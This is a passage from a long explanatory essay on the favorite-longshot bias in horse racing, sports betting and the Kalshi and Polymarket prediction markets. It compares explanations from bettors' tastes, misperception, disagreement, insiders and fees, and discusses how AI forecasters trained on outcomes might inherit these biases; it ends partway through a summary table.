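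Contracts can also be underpriced on average and still have a negative average return. Counted by contract, Polymarket's longshots won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, even though their average return was negative. This could happen if half the contracts cost 1 cent and never won, and the other half cost 9 cents and won 11% of the time. The first half would be overpriced by one point and lose 100%, while the second would be underpriced by two points and gain 22%. On average, the contracts would be underpriced by half a point, but the average return would be a loss of 39%.

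Which of the three weightings is best depends on the purpose. Weighting by dollars measures what bettors lost. Weighting by contract suits a reader who looks up a random price on the site. Weighting by event comes closest to counting independent pieces of evidence, since one result can settle dozens of related contracts. Developers who train a forecaster on many questions about the same event face a similar choice about how to weight them.

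The results by subject are just as uneven. Longshot buyers lost money in politics (16% by contract and 46% by dollars) and in crypto (15% and 13%), while buyers of favorites made small gains in both. In weather, longshot buyers lost 25% by contract but gained 25% by dollars. Sports showed no clear bias in either calculation, although most sports in Whelan's bookmaker data show one.

Polymarket also allows a more direct test of whether fees sustain the bias, because only some of its markets charge them. By contract, longshots lost 5% in markets without fees and 13% in markets with them, as expected if fees sustain the bias. By dollars, however, they lost 21% without fees and gained 10% with them, though both intervals include zero. Heavy trading did not reduce the losses either, as longshots in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading lost 29%, compared with 4 to 7% in the other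 three quarters. Low trading costs may make pricing errors easier to correct, but they have not been enough to remove the errors on Kalshi and Polymarket.

### Correcting the prices

The bias differs between subjects, so moving every price a fixed distance away from 50% on the log-odds scale would not correct it. Using a flexible curve instead of a fitted slope, Le estimated that contracts priced at 75 cents paid out 89% of the time in politics, 75% in crypto and 69% in weather. Raising all of these prices to 80 cents would leave the politics prices too low, make the accurate crypto prices too high, and make the weather prices even less accurate.

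Fitting a separate correction to each subject does not guarantee an improvement. Qiu and Qiu fitted a smooth curve to temperature prices up to the end of May and applied it to the events of July. The scores improved, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the prices were already nearly right, so correcting the expensive contracts near the peak could not help much. The curve also made the same adjustment at every horizon, even though the error in those contracts was largest in the last 12 hours.

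Le's model of the slopes has a similar limit. When Le left out one of the 216 groups at a time and predicted its slope from the others, the model explained about 72% of the variation. When Le left out an entire subject, the model predicted its slopes poorly from the other subjects, so a correction for a new subject has to wait until enough of its own questions have resolved.

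## Explanations from bettors' tastes and beliefs

Trading costs explain how a pricing error can last, but not why bettors overpay for longshots. The two oldest explanations are that bettors enjoy long odds and accept a worse return to get them, and that they overestimate how often longshots win.

Griffith preferred the explanation from beliefs. According to *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect*, Preston and Baratta had shown in the laboratory a year before his article that people give small probabilities too much weight. The economist Martin Weitzman argued for the explanation from tastes in 1965. Jullien and Salanié describe how he used 12,000 races at New York tracks to work out the tastes of an average bettor, whom he called "Mr. Avmart" (average man at the race track). Mr. Avmart knew every horse's chances and liked risk.

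### Two formulas for the same odds

Suppose that horse A wins with probability p_A and has odds of O_A/1, and that horse B has p_B and O_B/1. If bettors are willing to back either horse, the two bets must look equally good to them. Snowberg and Wolfers write each explanation as a version of this condition. The first is a taste for risk:

p_A · U(O_A) = p_B · U(O_B)

U is the bettor's utility, the value they place on an outcome. It is 0 for losing the bet and 1 for keeping the dollar. For a risk-neutral bettor, U(O) is O + 1, the money a winning one-dollar bet returns. For a bettor who loves risk, U rises faster than the money does.

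The second explanation is misperception:

π(p_A) · (O_A + 1) = π(p_B) · (O_B + 1)

These bettors are risk-neutral, but they act on π(p), a distorted version of the true chance p.

Suppose a track has no take and horses at 49/1 win 1% of their races, so fair odds would be 99/1. A winning $1 bet returns $50, including the stake. A risk-loving bettor knows the chance is 1%, but to them $50 is worth 100 times as much as $1, twice what it is worth to a risk-neutral bettor. Another bettor values money as a risk-neutral bettor does but mistakenly thinks the chance is 2%. Both find the bet exactly as good as keeping the dollar, so both accept the same odds.

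The same is true at any other odds. Win bets provide one number at each level of odds, the share of horses at those odds that won. A researcher can reproduce the whole return curve by setting either U(O) to 1/p or π(p) to 1/(O + 1), so more data on average returns cannot show which explanation is right.

Several other explanations are versions of these two. Any pleasure bettors take in bragging about a win at long odds is part of U, and any error they make by writing off some of their losses as bad luck is part of π. Jullien and Salanié describe a theory of the second kind, by Robert Henery, in which bettors treat the chance of losing as about 97.5% of its true value. A horse with a 1% chance of winning then seems to them to have a chance of about 3.5%.

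### The Prelec weighting function

Snowberg and Wolfers calculated the π that would explain American odds and found that a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec fits it closely:

ln π(p) = −(−ln p)^a, with a = 0.928

When a is 1, π(p) equals p, so there is no distortion. When a is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. For a 1% chance, −ln p is 4.605. Raising this to the power 0.928 gives 4.126, and e to the power −4.126 gives a weight of 1.6%. The table gives the results for other probabilities.

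| True chance | Weight when a = 0.928 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 49.1% |
| 90% | 88.3% |
| 99% | 98.6% |

The distortion never exceeds about two percentage points, but a bettor who pays for a 1.6% chance and gets a 1% chance loses 38% of the stake on average, even before the take. On the log-odds scale, a line through the 1% and 99% rows has a calibration slope of about 1.10, so the probabilities are mildly compressed.

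The formula cannot describe how bettors price every race. Whatever the value of a, it overweights chances below 37% and underweights chances above that. In a race where every horse's chance is below 37%, it would make every horse overpriced, which is impossible. The curve is better understood as an average over many races.

### A test with compound bets

To separate the two explanations, Snowberg and Wolfers looked at compound bets. An exacta names the first two horses in order, a quinella names the first two in either order, and a trifecta names the first three in order. They estimated U and π from win bets alone, then asked which better predicted the payouts on compound bets.

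Let q be the chance that B comes second if A wins, and let the exacta on A and then B pay E/1. The two formulas become:

- Taste for risk: p_A · q · U(E) = 1
- Misperception: π(p_A) · π(q) · (E + 1) = 1

A risk-loving bettor judges the bet as a whole and pays extra for a small chance of a large payout. A bettor who misperceives probabilities judges each of the two steps separately, and the overpricing depends on how much they distort each probability.

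Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1. Bets in this range lose about as much as the average bet, so apart from the take their odds are roughly right, and the horses have a 20% and a 10% chance of winning. If A wins, the other horses share the remaining 80%, so B's chance of second place is 10/80, or 12.5%. The exacta with A first and B second therefore wins 2.5% of the time, or once in 40. Misperception doesn't distort the 20% or the 12.5% much, so it implies odds of 39/1. For the reverse order, the same calculation gives 10% × 20/90, or 2.2%, and odds of 44/1.

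If a taste for risk explains the bias, the exacta should pay less than 39/1. Snowberg and Wolfers estimate from win bets that a risk-loving bettor would accept 39/1 on a bet that wins once in 54 times, so such a bettor would accept shorter odds on one that wins once in 40. The actual odds on such exactas averaged 39/1 and 44/1, as misperception implies.

The full test used Snowberg and Wolfers' American data, which include payouts only for winning combinations. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual prices, as a percentage of the actual price.

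| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, taste for risk | Average error, misperception | Misperception closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% of bets |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% of bets |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% of bets |

Misperception did better on all three bets, and by far the most on trifectas, which have the longest odds. But it was still not very accurate, and its advantage on quinellas was small. The method for calculating q could also be wrong, because a favorite that fails to win may be injured and so unlikely to come second. When Snowberg and Wolfers instead estimated q directly from past results, misperception still did better, though it was closer on only 51.3% of quinellas.

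A second test was more decisive. When horses A and B finish in the first two places, the exacta and quinella payouts together imply a probability that A won. Snowberg and Wolfers calculated this probability under each explanation for 60,288 races and compared it with which horse had won. The coefficient relating the predictions to the results would be 1 if the predictions were perfect. It was 0.63 for misperception and −0.59 for the taste for risk, which means that horses tended to win less often when the taste for risk implied a higher probability.

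The negative result arises because the risk-love formula overestimates how unlikely a combination at long odds was. When A at 4/1 beats B at 9/1, the recorded exacta odds are 39/1. The formula assumes that bettors' tastes distort these odds and implies that the combination was very unlikely, which gives A only a 40% chance of having beaten B. When B wins, the recorded exacta odds are 44/1, and the same reasoning makes B's victory unlikely and gives A a 65% chance. The formula therefore gives A a lower chance in the races that A won than in those B won.

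Snowberg and Wolfers point out that these tests support only one kind of misperception, in which bettors distort the probability of each step separately. Bettors who correctly calculated the exacta's 2.5% chance and then distorted that number would produce the same prices as risk-loving bettors. Distortion at each step also agrees better with laboratory experiments on multi-stage gambles.

π may describe a preference rather than a misperception. A bettor may know that a horse has a 1% chance of winning and still give that chance a weight of 1.6% when deciding whether to bet. The compound bets show that bettors' choices depend on a distorted function of probability, but not whether bettors believe the distorted numbers.

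### The case for tastes

A bettor can like long odds without liking risk in general. For example, suppose one bet wins $90 with a 10% chance and otherwise loses $10, and another wins $10 with a 90% chance and otherwise loses $90. Both break even on average and have the same variance, the usual measure of risk. They differ in skewness, because the first offers a small chance of a large gain and the second a small chance of a large loss.

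In 1998 the economists Joseph Golec and Maurry Tamarkin argued that racetrack bettors love skewness, not risk. Earlier estimates of risk-loving utility had fitted strong favorites poorly, so they tried a more flexible curve, which Jullien and Salanié give as:

u(R) = −0.071 + 0.076R − 0.004R² + 0.0002R³

R is the odds. The negative coefficient on R² represents a dislike of variance, and the positive coefficient on R³ represents a liking for skewness. With these rounded coefficients, bettors avoid risk at odds shorter than about 7/1 and seek it at longer odds.

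Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider object that racetrack bets that differ in skewness also differ in variance, so Golec and Tamarkin could not tell which of the two mattered. They used 4.45 million choices in Omaha poker games, where they could match each gamble with another of the same variance and opposite skewness. Skewness strongly affected how much risk the players took, and variance did not. This is good evidence that a taste for skewness exists, at least among poker players. Golec and Tamarkin's explanation of racetrack odds still has a problem, because their curve is a utility function of money, the kind that did badly on compound bets.

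Win bets alone can provide some evidence if researchers compare whole races instead of averages. A horse at 10/1 may face one strong favorite or a dozen equal rivals, and the two formulas then imply different chances for it. Snowberg and Wolfers cite two studies that took this approach, though both had to assume particular shapes for the curves. Amit Gandhi's 2007 study supported the explanation based on preferences, while an earlier one by Jullien and Salanié supported misperceptions.

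Jullien and Salanié's result also shows how hard it is to tell bettors' tastes from their beliefs. In their British races, bettors gave roughly the right weight to the chance of winning but too much to the chance of losing, especially when that chance was around 20%, which made favorites look worse than they were. But the same estimates fit bettors who judge the chances correctly and enjoy less likely bets more, and Jullien and Salanié conclude that the data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

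The most direct evidence for preferences comes from team sports. In *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020) compared two bets on each of 36,609 American college and professional basketball and football games from 2005 to 2013. A moneyline bet is on which team will win, so underdogs have long odds. A point-spread bet offers about an even chance of winning and the same payout on either side.

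Moskowitz and Vasudevan compared moneyline and spread bets on the same games and found the bias only in the moneyline. When they sorted the bets into ten groups, moneyline bets on the biggest underdogs lost 22.6% and those on the biggest favorites lost 0.5%. Spread bets lost between 2.8% and 6.3%, with no significant differences among the groups. Bettors who overrated weak teams should lose more on underdogs in both kinds of bet, so Moskowitz and Vasudevan conclude that bettors judge the teams accurately and that a preference for long odds is the likelier cause.

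Bettors could still be right about the expected margin of victory and wrong about how much margins vary. Suppose a team is favored by 14 points. If margins have a standard deviation of 12 points, the underdog wins about 12% of the time. Bettors who think the standard deviation is 14 points would put its chance at 16% but still see the spread bet as even. Moskowitz and Vasudevan think this mistake is unlikely, because the variation in margins is about the same in all games and bettors predict total scores well, but they cannot rule it out.

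A larger problem is that the misperception Snowberg and Wolfers describe would produce the same pattern. The Prelec curve barely changes a 50% chance, and it changes both sides of a spread bet equally, so it would leave spread bets unbiased and make moneyline bets on underdogs too expensive. The comparison is strong evidence that bettors do not overrate weak teams, but it provides little evidence about whether they misjudge small probabilities.

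The two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. Moskowitz and Vasudevan explain the moneyline odds with cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses separately and give unlikely outcomes extra weight. When they assume that bettors value money in proportion to its amount, the extra weight is small, much as in Snowberg and Wolfers' estimate. They treat this weight as part of bettors' preferences, while Snowberg and Wolfers call it a misperception. They also cite *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, by Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues, as finding a role for both preferences and misperceptions.

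Estimates of bettors' preferences also depend on how much people bet, which most racetrack data do not include. When Moskowitz and Vasudevan assumed equal stakes on both teams, losses seemed to matter 1.5 to 3.2 times as much to bettors as gains. When they instead used estimates of the actual stakes, which were larger on favorites, losses seemed to matter slightly less than gains.

### Habitual longshot buyers on Polymarket

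Studies of odds must infer tastes from prices, but Polymarket's public records show what each account buys. If a taste for long odds causes the bias, some people should repeatedly buy longshots. To find them, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts each month by how much of their spending in the previous six months went to contracts below 10 cents, after adjusting for trading activity and subject. They then followed the top tenth.

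These wallets kept buying longshots. They accounted for 26.6% of the next month's longshot spending by all ranked wallets. Six months later, when the ranking used entirely new purchases, 30.4% of them were still in the top tenth, three times what chance would produce.

But their longshots lost 21.96%, only slightly more than the 20.33% lost by other wallets' longshots. Inexperience does not explain the losses either. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided wallets into five groups by experience, longshots lost money in every group, with losses ranging from 38% among the least experienced to 22% among the most experienced.

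Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that an identifiable group with unusual tastes sustains the bias. That is reasonable, but equal returns are weak evidence against tastes in general. Two people who buy the same contract at the same price get the same return, even if one loves long odds and the other has misjudged the probability. A strong taste for longshots would mainly affect how many a person buys, and habitual buyers do buy more. The bias could also come from a milder taste that most traders share.

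Misperception only partly fits these prices. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each contract equal weight, the largest errors were in the middle of the price range. Contracts at around 35 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at around 60 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Errors among longshots were at most about half a point. The Prelec curve is compatible with small errors at very low prices, but with the racetrack value of 0.928, the curve would produce almost no error at 35 cents and an error of less than two points at 60.

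### Which errors a forecaster can copy

For an AI forecaster, the probabilities bettors would give if asked matter more than which formula fits the odds. In the earlier example of a horse at 49/1 that wins 1% of its races, backers with a taste for long odds would say 1%. They overpay because they want the chance to win $49, but a forecaster that earns only a score cannot win that prize. Under a proper scoring rule, raising its forecast from 1% to 2% would only worsen its expected score.

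Backers who misjudge the horse would say it has a 2% chance of winning. They might also write that number in a racing column or forum post, and readers who trusted it could repeat the mistake without placing a bet. Language models learn from such text, so they can pick up the error too.

Odds alone cannot show which answer the bettors would give, and even the compound bets don't show whether people believe the distorted probability or only act on it. Bettors' tastes can also distort a model's forecasts, since a model that copies 2% from the odds makes the same error whatever caused it. But tastes affect the model only through prices, while a mistaken belief can spread through any written estimate.

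In an early version of their paper, Green and colleagues show that the favorite-longshot bias can arise simply because some bettors believe the odds that tracks predict before betting opens. They also doubt the two classic explanations, bettors' tastes and misperceptions, because the bias varies so much between tracks. They argue that either explanation would require bettors to differ greatly from one track to the next for no apparent reason.

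## Explanations from market rules and mixed opinions

A market can also misprice longshots even when no bettor prefers long odds or misjudges small probabilities. Bettors may trust a misleading forecast, disagree, or know things others don't. Fees and delayed payouts also affect which bets are worth making.

### Misleading odds at American racetracks

Green, Lee and Rothschild blame the bias on published odds called the morning line. Before betting opens, a track's oddsmaker predicts the final odds for every horse. The prediction doesn't affect payouts, but tracks print it in the race card and show it on the display board, and inexperienced bettors may take it as a guide to the horses' chances.

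The morning line is a poor guide. Oddsmakers rarely publish odds shorter than 1/1 or longer than 30/1, although the final odds often fall outside this range. Green and colleagues compared the chances implied by the morning line with the results.

| Morning-line odds | Implied chance | Horses | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | About 40% | 557 | 56% |
| 30/1 | About 3% | 7,869 | 1.1% |
| 50/1 or longer | About 2% | 588 | 0.3% |

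Their model has two kinds of bettors, those who believe the morning line and those who know the true chances. Suppose a track takes 20% of the pool and a favorite has a 60% chance of beating its only rival, but the morning line implies 50% each. The bettors who believe the morning line split their money evenly, so either horse would pay $1.60 per dollar. A dollar on the favorite then returns 96 cents on average, and a dollar on the rival returns 64 cents.

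In the model, professionals who receive a rebate from the track bet on the favorite until they can no longer profit. The track earns most by setting the rebate at about 13 cents per dollar bet. The professionals then stop when the favorite returns 87 cents per dollar, which leaves the rival returning 71 cents, and the track also collects fees on their bets. Green and colleagues estimate that misleading odds raise some tracks' betting income by as much as 25%, though this doesn't show that oddsmakers mislead people on purpose.

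This explanation fits the differences between tracks better than any other. At tracks where the morning line was less accurate, people who bet on horses at random lost more, with a correlation of −0.63 between the line's error and average returns. When Green and colleagues adjusted for the mix of odds at each track, the correlation was still −0.61. Their model missed actual returns by an average of 3.8 cents, compared with 7.0 cents for a model in which bettors misperceive probabilities and 9.2 cents for one in which they enjoy risk. Tracks in Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand publish ratings instead of predicted odds, and final odds there show no favorite-longshot bias.

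Thirty tracks are a small sample, and some other difference between them could affect both the morning line and the betting. The explanation also doesn't apply to Kalshi or Polymarket, which have no morning line. But it shows how a biased forecast can bias prices.

### Disagreement in a betting pool

In 1977 the economist Mukhtar Ali showed that disagreement among bettors is enough to bias a betting pool, even if the typical bettor is right. Whelan prefers this explanation for pooled betting because it does not require irrational bets or a love of risk.

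Suppose a team has a 10% chance of winning a match, so the fair odds are 9/1, and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly from 0% to 20%. At 9/1, half the bettors would back the team, because half think its chance is above 10%. But if half the money were on each team, the pool would pay even odds, so the odds cannot stay at 9/1.

As the longshot's odds shorten, more bettors switch to the favorite. The odds settle when the longshot has 16.7% of the money, because at that point 16.7% of the bettors think its chance is higher than 16.7%. Only the most optimistic bettors still back the longshot, but they bet enough to make it too expensive. Without a track take, its backers get back 60 cents per dollar on average, and the favorite's backers get $1.08.

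If estimates range evenly from p − σ to p + σ around the true chance p, Whelan's equations imply a price of:

price = (p + σ) / (1 + 2σ)

This moves every price toward 50%, and wider disagreement moves it further. When estimates are within five points of a true chance of 10%, the price is 13.6% instead of 16.7%. Bets on the least likely outcomes lose the largest percentage, which matches the steep fall in returns at long odds.

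### What a price reveals about average opinion

The same problem can arise on an exchange. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) asked what can be inferred from a price if traders have limited budgets, care only about expected profit and spend everything on the side they think is too cheap.

At a price of 10 cents, ten "yes" contracts cost $1, and the ten matching "no" contracts cost $9. The price is therefore stable only if 10% of the money is on "yes". If traders' budgets are unrelated to their opinions, one trader in ten thinks the probability is above 10%, and the other nine think it is below.

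The price doesn't show how far traders' beliefs are above or below it. At a price of 10 cents, if nine traders say just under 10% and the tenth is certain the event will happen, their average belief is about 19%. If nine say it is impossible and the tenth says just over 10%, the average is about 1%. In general, a price of p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At 50 cents, the range is 25% to 75%.

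Learning from the price may not help. If all the traders move their estimates partway toward it, nobody changes sides and the price stays the same. But in Manski's result, the price is in the middle of the range of possible average beliefs. The direction of any error depends on how opinions are distributed, so longshots won't necessarily be too expensive.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, called Manski's example a worst case. Manski's traders stake their whole budget even if their estimate differs from the price by a hundredth of a cent. Cautious traders would stake less when the difference is small. If traders have logarithmic utility, meaning a given percentage change in wealth always matters equally to them, each buys in proportion to the gap between their estimate and the price. The price then equals the average belief, provided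 richer traders do not hold different opinions from poorer ones.

Other degrees of caution made little difference in their simulations. When estimates covered a range of ten percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average estimate. The gap grew when opinions were more spread out and was largest for prices near zero or a dollar.

The direction of the error depends on traders' risk aversion. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that only logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average belief for every possible distribution of opinions. If opinions are symmetric around their average, traders who are less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies produce the favorite-longshot bias. For a standard family of utility functions, more risk-averse traders produce the opposite bias.

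Wolfers and Zitzewitz found some evidence of the opposite bias in a free American football forecasting contest. An average of 1,320 entrants per game stated probabilities, which the organizers graded with a version of the Brier score. Prices on a real-money exchange were further from 50% than the entrants' average forecast, as the model implies when traders are quite cautious. However, the entrants may have held different opinions from the exchange's traders.

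The price also depends on how much each person buys. The median trade on Kalshi was only $35, so Bürgi and colleagues doubt that traders stake amounts in proportion to their wealth, as logarithmic utility requires. If everyone instead bought one contract whatever its price, there would have to be as many "yes" buyers as "no" buyers, so the price would equal the median belief. Disagreement alone would then cause no bias if the median belief was right.

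Some traders also have money at risk outside the market. He and Treich show that these traders may knowingly overpay for contracts as insurance, because the contracts pay when they need the money most. Suppose all traders have $100 and logarithmic utility, put the chance of a disaster at 10% on average, and would each lose $20 if it happened. He and Treich's formula then gives a price of 12.2 cents.

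### Averages of partial evidence

Even a price that equals the average belief can be a poor forecast. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made a related argument in reply to Manski, that the case for prediction markets had always been that prices predict events well, not that they equal average beliefs.

Suppose two people start from 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70% on its own. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify about 84%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they move the odds from even to 49 to 9. In log-odds, the combined evidence adds up to 1.69, twice the average forecast's 0.85.

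Both people are calibrated, but their average is still too close to 50% because each forecast leaves out what the other person knows. If they had read the same news report, 70% would be right. The best correction depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which can't be worked out from the two forecasts alone. The same applies to an average of several AI answers based on different evidence.

This could also explain the result of the football contest. If the players knew different things about the teams, their average forecast would be too close to 50%, and the more extreme market prices could be better forecasts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that beliefs may instead be noisy estimates of the true probability. In that case the errors cancel out, and the average is a good estimate.

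Traders can avoid the compression by learning from one another. Someone who sees a well-informed person raise their estimate from 50% to 70% can combine that with their own evidence and bid up to 84 cents. They can do this on an exchange at any time before the market closes, but in a betting pool they may learn what others know only from the final odds, when it is too late to bet.

*Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) uses this to explain the favorite-longshot bias at racetracks. Suppose ten people each receive a private tip about a race between two equally matched horses. Each tip is right 60% of the time, and everyone bets $1 on the horse they hear about. If seven back horse A and three back horse B, the pool implies a 70% probability that A wins. But A has four more tips than B, and each extra tip multiplies A's odds by 1.5, so the tips justify a probability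 of about 84%. All ten bettors would like to back A once they see the odds, but the pool has closed.

Weak information can reverse the bias. If each tip were right only 52% of the time, the same seven-to-three split would imply a 58% chance that the favorite wins, and the favorite would be too expensive. Ottaviani and Sørensen's earlier paper, *Noise, Information and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2005), shows that the direction of the bias depends on how much private information bettors have relative to the noise in the betting.

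The theory can therefore allow for tracks without the usual bias, but it's hard to test without knowing what bettors know. The bias is absent in Hong Kong, where large pools reward careful research. If that research gives bettors more private information, the theory implies that the bias should be stronger there. The theory also doesn't explain the bias in bookmakers' odds, because a customer who takes fixed odds knows the payout in advance.

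### Insiders and bookmakers

Bookmakers lose money to customers who know more than they do. In the early 1990s the economist Hyun Song Shin argued that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves.

Suppose customers bet $100 on a race, including $2 from insiders who know which horse will win. The other customers spread their $98 in proportion to the horses' true chances, so they bet $1.96 on a horse with a 2% chance. If that horse wins, the insiders have bet another $2 on it, and the bookmaker has to pay out on about twice as much money. To break even, the bookmaker must offer about 24/1 instead of the fair 49/1, which raises the implied probability from 2% to about 4%.

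A favorite with a 50% chance attracts $49 from ordinary customers. The insiders' $2 makes little difference to the payout when it wins, so the bookmaker only needs to raise the favorite's implied probability to 51%. For the longshot, the same few insiders cause the bookmaker to double the implied probability.

In this example, ordinary customers stake the same amounts whatever the odds. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025) examines a more realistic market, where customers judge the chances correctly on average, and finds that a small share of insiders has little effect on the relative prices of favorites and longshots. Fear of insiders may still matter in a race where a stable has hidden a horse's ability, but it is a weaker explanation for the bias across thousands of soccer and tennis matches.

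For those markets, Whelan suggests that the bias arises because customers disagree and bookmakers are cautious. A $10 bet at 49/1 could cost the bookmaker $490, compared with $10 for the same stake at even odds. Bookmakers who dislike such risks will want a larger margin on longshots. Whelan shows that the resulting odds resemble those in the data, even when bookmakers compete.

### Makers and takers on Kalshi

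Kalshi has no bookmaker, but its traders also need to worry about who accepts their offers. Makers post offers that may never be accepted, while takers trade immediately at a worse price. In May 2025, for example, traders could buy "yes" on monthly US inflation exceeding 0.3% for 32 cents, or bid 28 cents and hope someone accepted.

In Bürgi and colleagues' model, traders either accept an existing offer or post a bid, depending on which they expect to earn more from. Suppose a trader can buy at 32 cents plus a fee, or post a bid at 28 cents that has a 60% chance of being accepted. A trader who puts the probability at 45% takes the offer, because they expect to earn 11.5 cents from it and 10.2 cents from posting the bid. At 35%, the expected earnings fall to 1.5 cents from taking the offer and 4.2 cents from posting, so the trader posts. In this example, only traders who put the probability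 above about 42% pay the higher price.

Takers therefore hold more extreme opinions than makers and should do worse. On Kalshi, they lost an average of 31.5% per contract after fees, compared with 9.6% for makers. Takers also bought 56.5% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less, where the losses were heaviest.

But disagreement and trading costs could not reproduce the full pattern. When Bürgi and colleagues assumed that opinions were correct on average, makers in the model made money at every price, and the most on cheap contracts. Actual makers lost money on cheap contracts. To match the data, the average opinion had to be too close to 50%:

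average belief = p + β(0.5 − p)

Here p is the true chance. The best-fitting values of β were between 0.06 and 0.12. With the preferred value of 0.09, traders on average give a 5% event a 9% chance and a 95% event a 91% chance.

Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest and attribute it to people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities. The bias is larger than the distortion Snowberg and Wolfers inferred from racetrack odds, where a 5% chance gets a weight of 6.3%. If each trader had only part of the evidence, their average belief would be compressed in a similar way even if every trader were calibrated, so the bias need not be a psychological error. The model provides good evidence that average beliefs on Kalshi are compressed, but it can't identify the cause.

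Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%, often within days, which should lead others to copy them and push prices up. Bürgi and colleagues give several reasons why this had not happened by April 2025. The markets were small, and in the inflation example only $33.60 of "yes" was available at 32 cents. Traders may also not have known about the bias. Finally, returns on single contracts were risky, with a standard deviation of 33%. This is the least convincing reason, because spreading money over 1,000 unrelated contracts would reduce the standard deviation to about 1%.

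### Fees and tied-up money

Fees are a larger share of the cost of cheap contracts. Under Kalshi's old formula, a taker who bought 100 contracts at 5 cents paid $5 plus a 34-cent fee, and a taker who bought the opposite side for $95 paid the same fee. If the price were exactly right, the first would lose an average of 6.4% of the total paid, and the second 0.4%. Returns after fees can therefore show a favorite-longshot pattern even when prices have no bias.

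These fees make only very small pricing errors unprofitable to correct. A taker who buys "no" at 95 cents profits on average if the event's true chance is below 4.66%, so the fee allows an error of only a third of a cent. Kalshi's 5-cent contracts lost nearly five times that much on average before fees.

Traders also give up interest on money tied up in a contract. A trader who pays 97 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year earns about 3%. If a savings account pays 5%, the trader would do better to leave the money there. Nobody would pay more than about 95 cents for the contract, so the other side can stay at nearly 5 cents although it has no chance of winning. The person who buys that side also gives up interest, but only on 5 cents.

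This can explain overpriced longshots in markets that are a year or more from closing, and it fits the result on Intrade, where prices were biased only well before closing. But over ten days, 5% annual interest on 97 cents is about an eighth of a cent. This loss would disappear if the exchange paid the same interest on traders' stakes.

Neither cost changes what a trader believes, so these errors, like those from bettors' tastes, can reach an AI forecaster only through prices.

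### Differences between subjects and horizons

Interest costs are also far too small to explain Kalshi's political prices. Le's slope implies that a political contract priced at 70 cents between a week and a month before closing has about an 83% chance of paying out. Buyers would earn an average of 19% in less than a month, so the loss of savings interest would hardly deter traders who knew this.

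Disagreement explains more of the gap between a 70-cent price and a true chance of 83%, but probably not all of it. If opinions range evenly from 66% to 100%, Whelan's formula gives a price of about 75 cents. Any wider range centered on 83% would include beliefs above 100%, so this kind of disagreement cannot bring the price down to 70 cents.

A larger error could arise when each trader has only part of the evidence, which may explain why politics differs from other subjects. Evidence about an election or a vote in Congress is scattered among polls, local knowledge and private conversations. Traders in weather contracts mostly see the same public forecasts, so the average of their opinions leaves out less. Evidence also becomes more widely shared as an event approaches, which would explain why prices are usually less compressed near closing. This explanation is a guess, because trading records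 don't show what each trader knows.

Weather markets close to settlement are the hardest for all these explanations to account for. On Polymarket, the usual bias changed to overpriced favorites within two days. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, very cautious traders could produce overpriced favorites, but traders have no obvious reason to become so much more cautious in two days. They may instead trust the latest temperature readings and forecasts too much.

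## What outcome scoring removes and what human data brings back

Most explanations of betting market biases depend on money. An AI forecaster trained on outcomes pays no fees, ties up no savings and trades against nobody. But it can still pick up human errors from the people's writing its underlying model learned from. It can also pick them up from market prices, which some developers include in training or let it read while forecasting.

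### Why the true probability gets the best score

Suppose an event has a chance q of happening and a forecaster says p. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecast can change it. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best on average by giving the true chance.

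For a language model, q is the share of questions that resolve yes among those it can't distinguish. Suppose it can't distinguish events with a 10% chance from events with a 30% chance, and it gets equal numbers of both. Its best forecast is 20% for each event, which is calibrated but not very sharp.

Training reaches this optimum only if it has enough data. In the earlier example, the forecaster who correctly said 3% beat the one who said 5% by an average of only 0.0004 per question, and that gap has a standard deviation of about 0.007 across questions. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after almost 1,200 independent questions. The optimizer also has to find the best forecasts, and some common training algorithms distort the reward.

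The model must also face the same kind of questions in use as in training. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, entirely on outcomes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) later compared the trained model with the original on expected calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. On questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, training had reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.046. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, the trained model's error was 0.159, worse than the original's 0.097.

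### Market causes without a market

The table lists the main causes of mispricing in betting markets and whether each has a counterpart when outcomes alone determine a forecaster's score.

| Cause in a market | Counterpart under outcome scoring |
|---|---|
| Taste for long odds | None, because the score offers no jackpot |
| Misperception of small chances | None in the score, but the starting model may have learned it from human writing |
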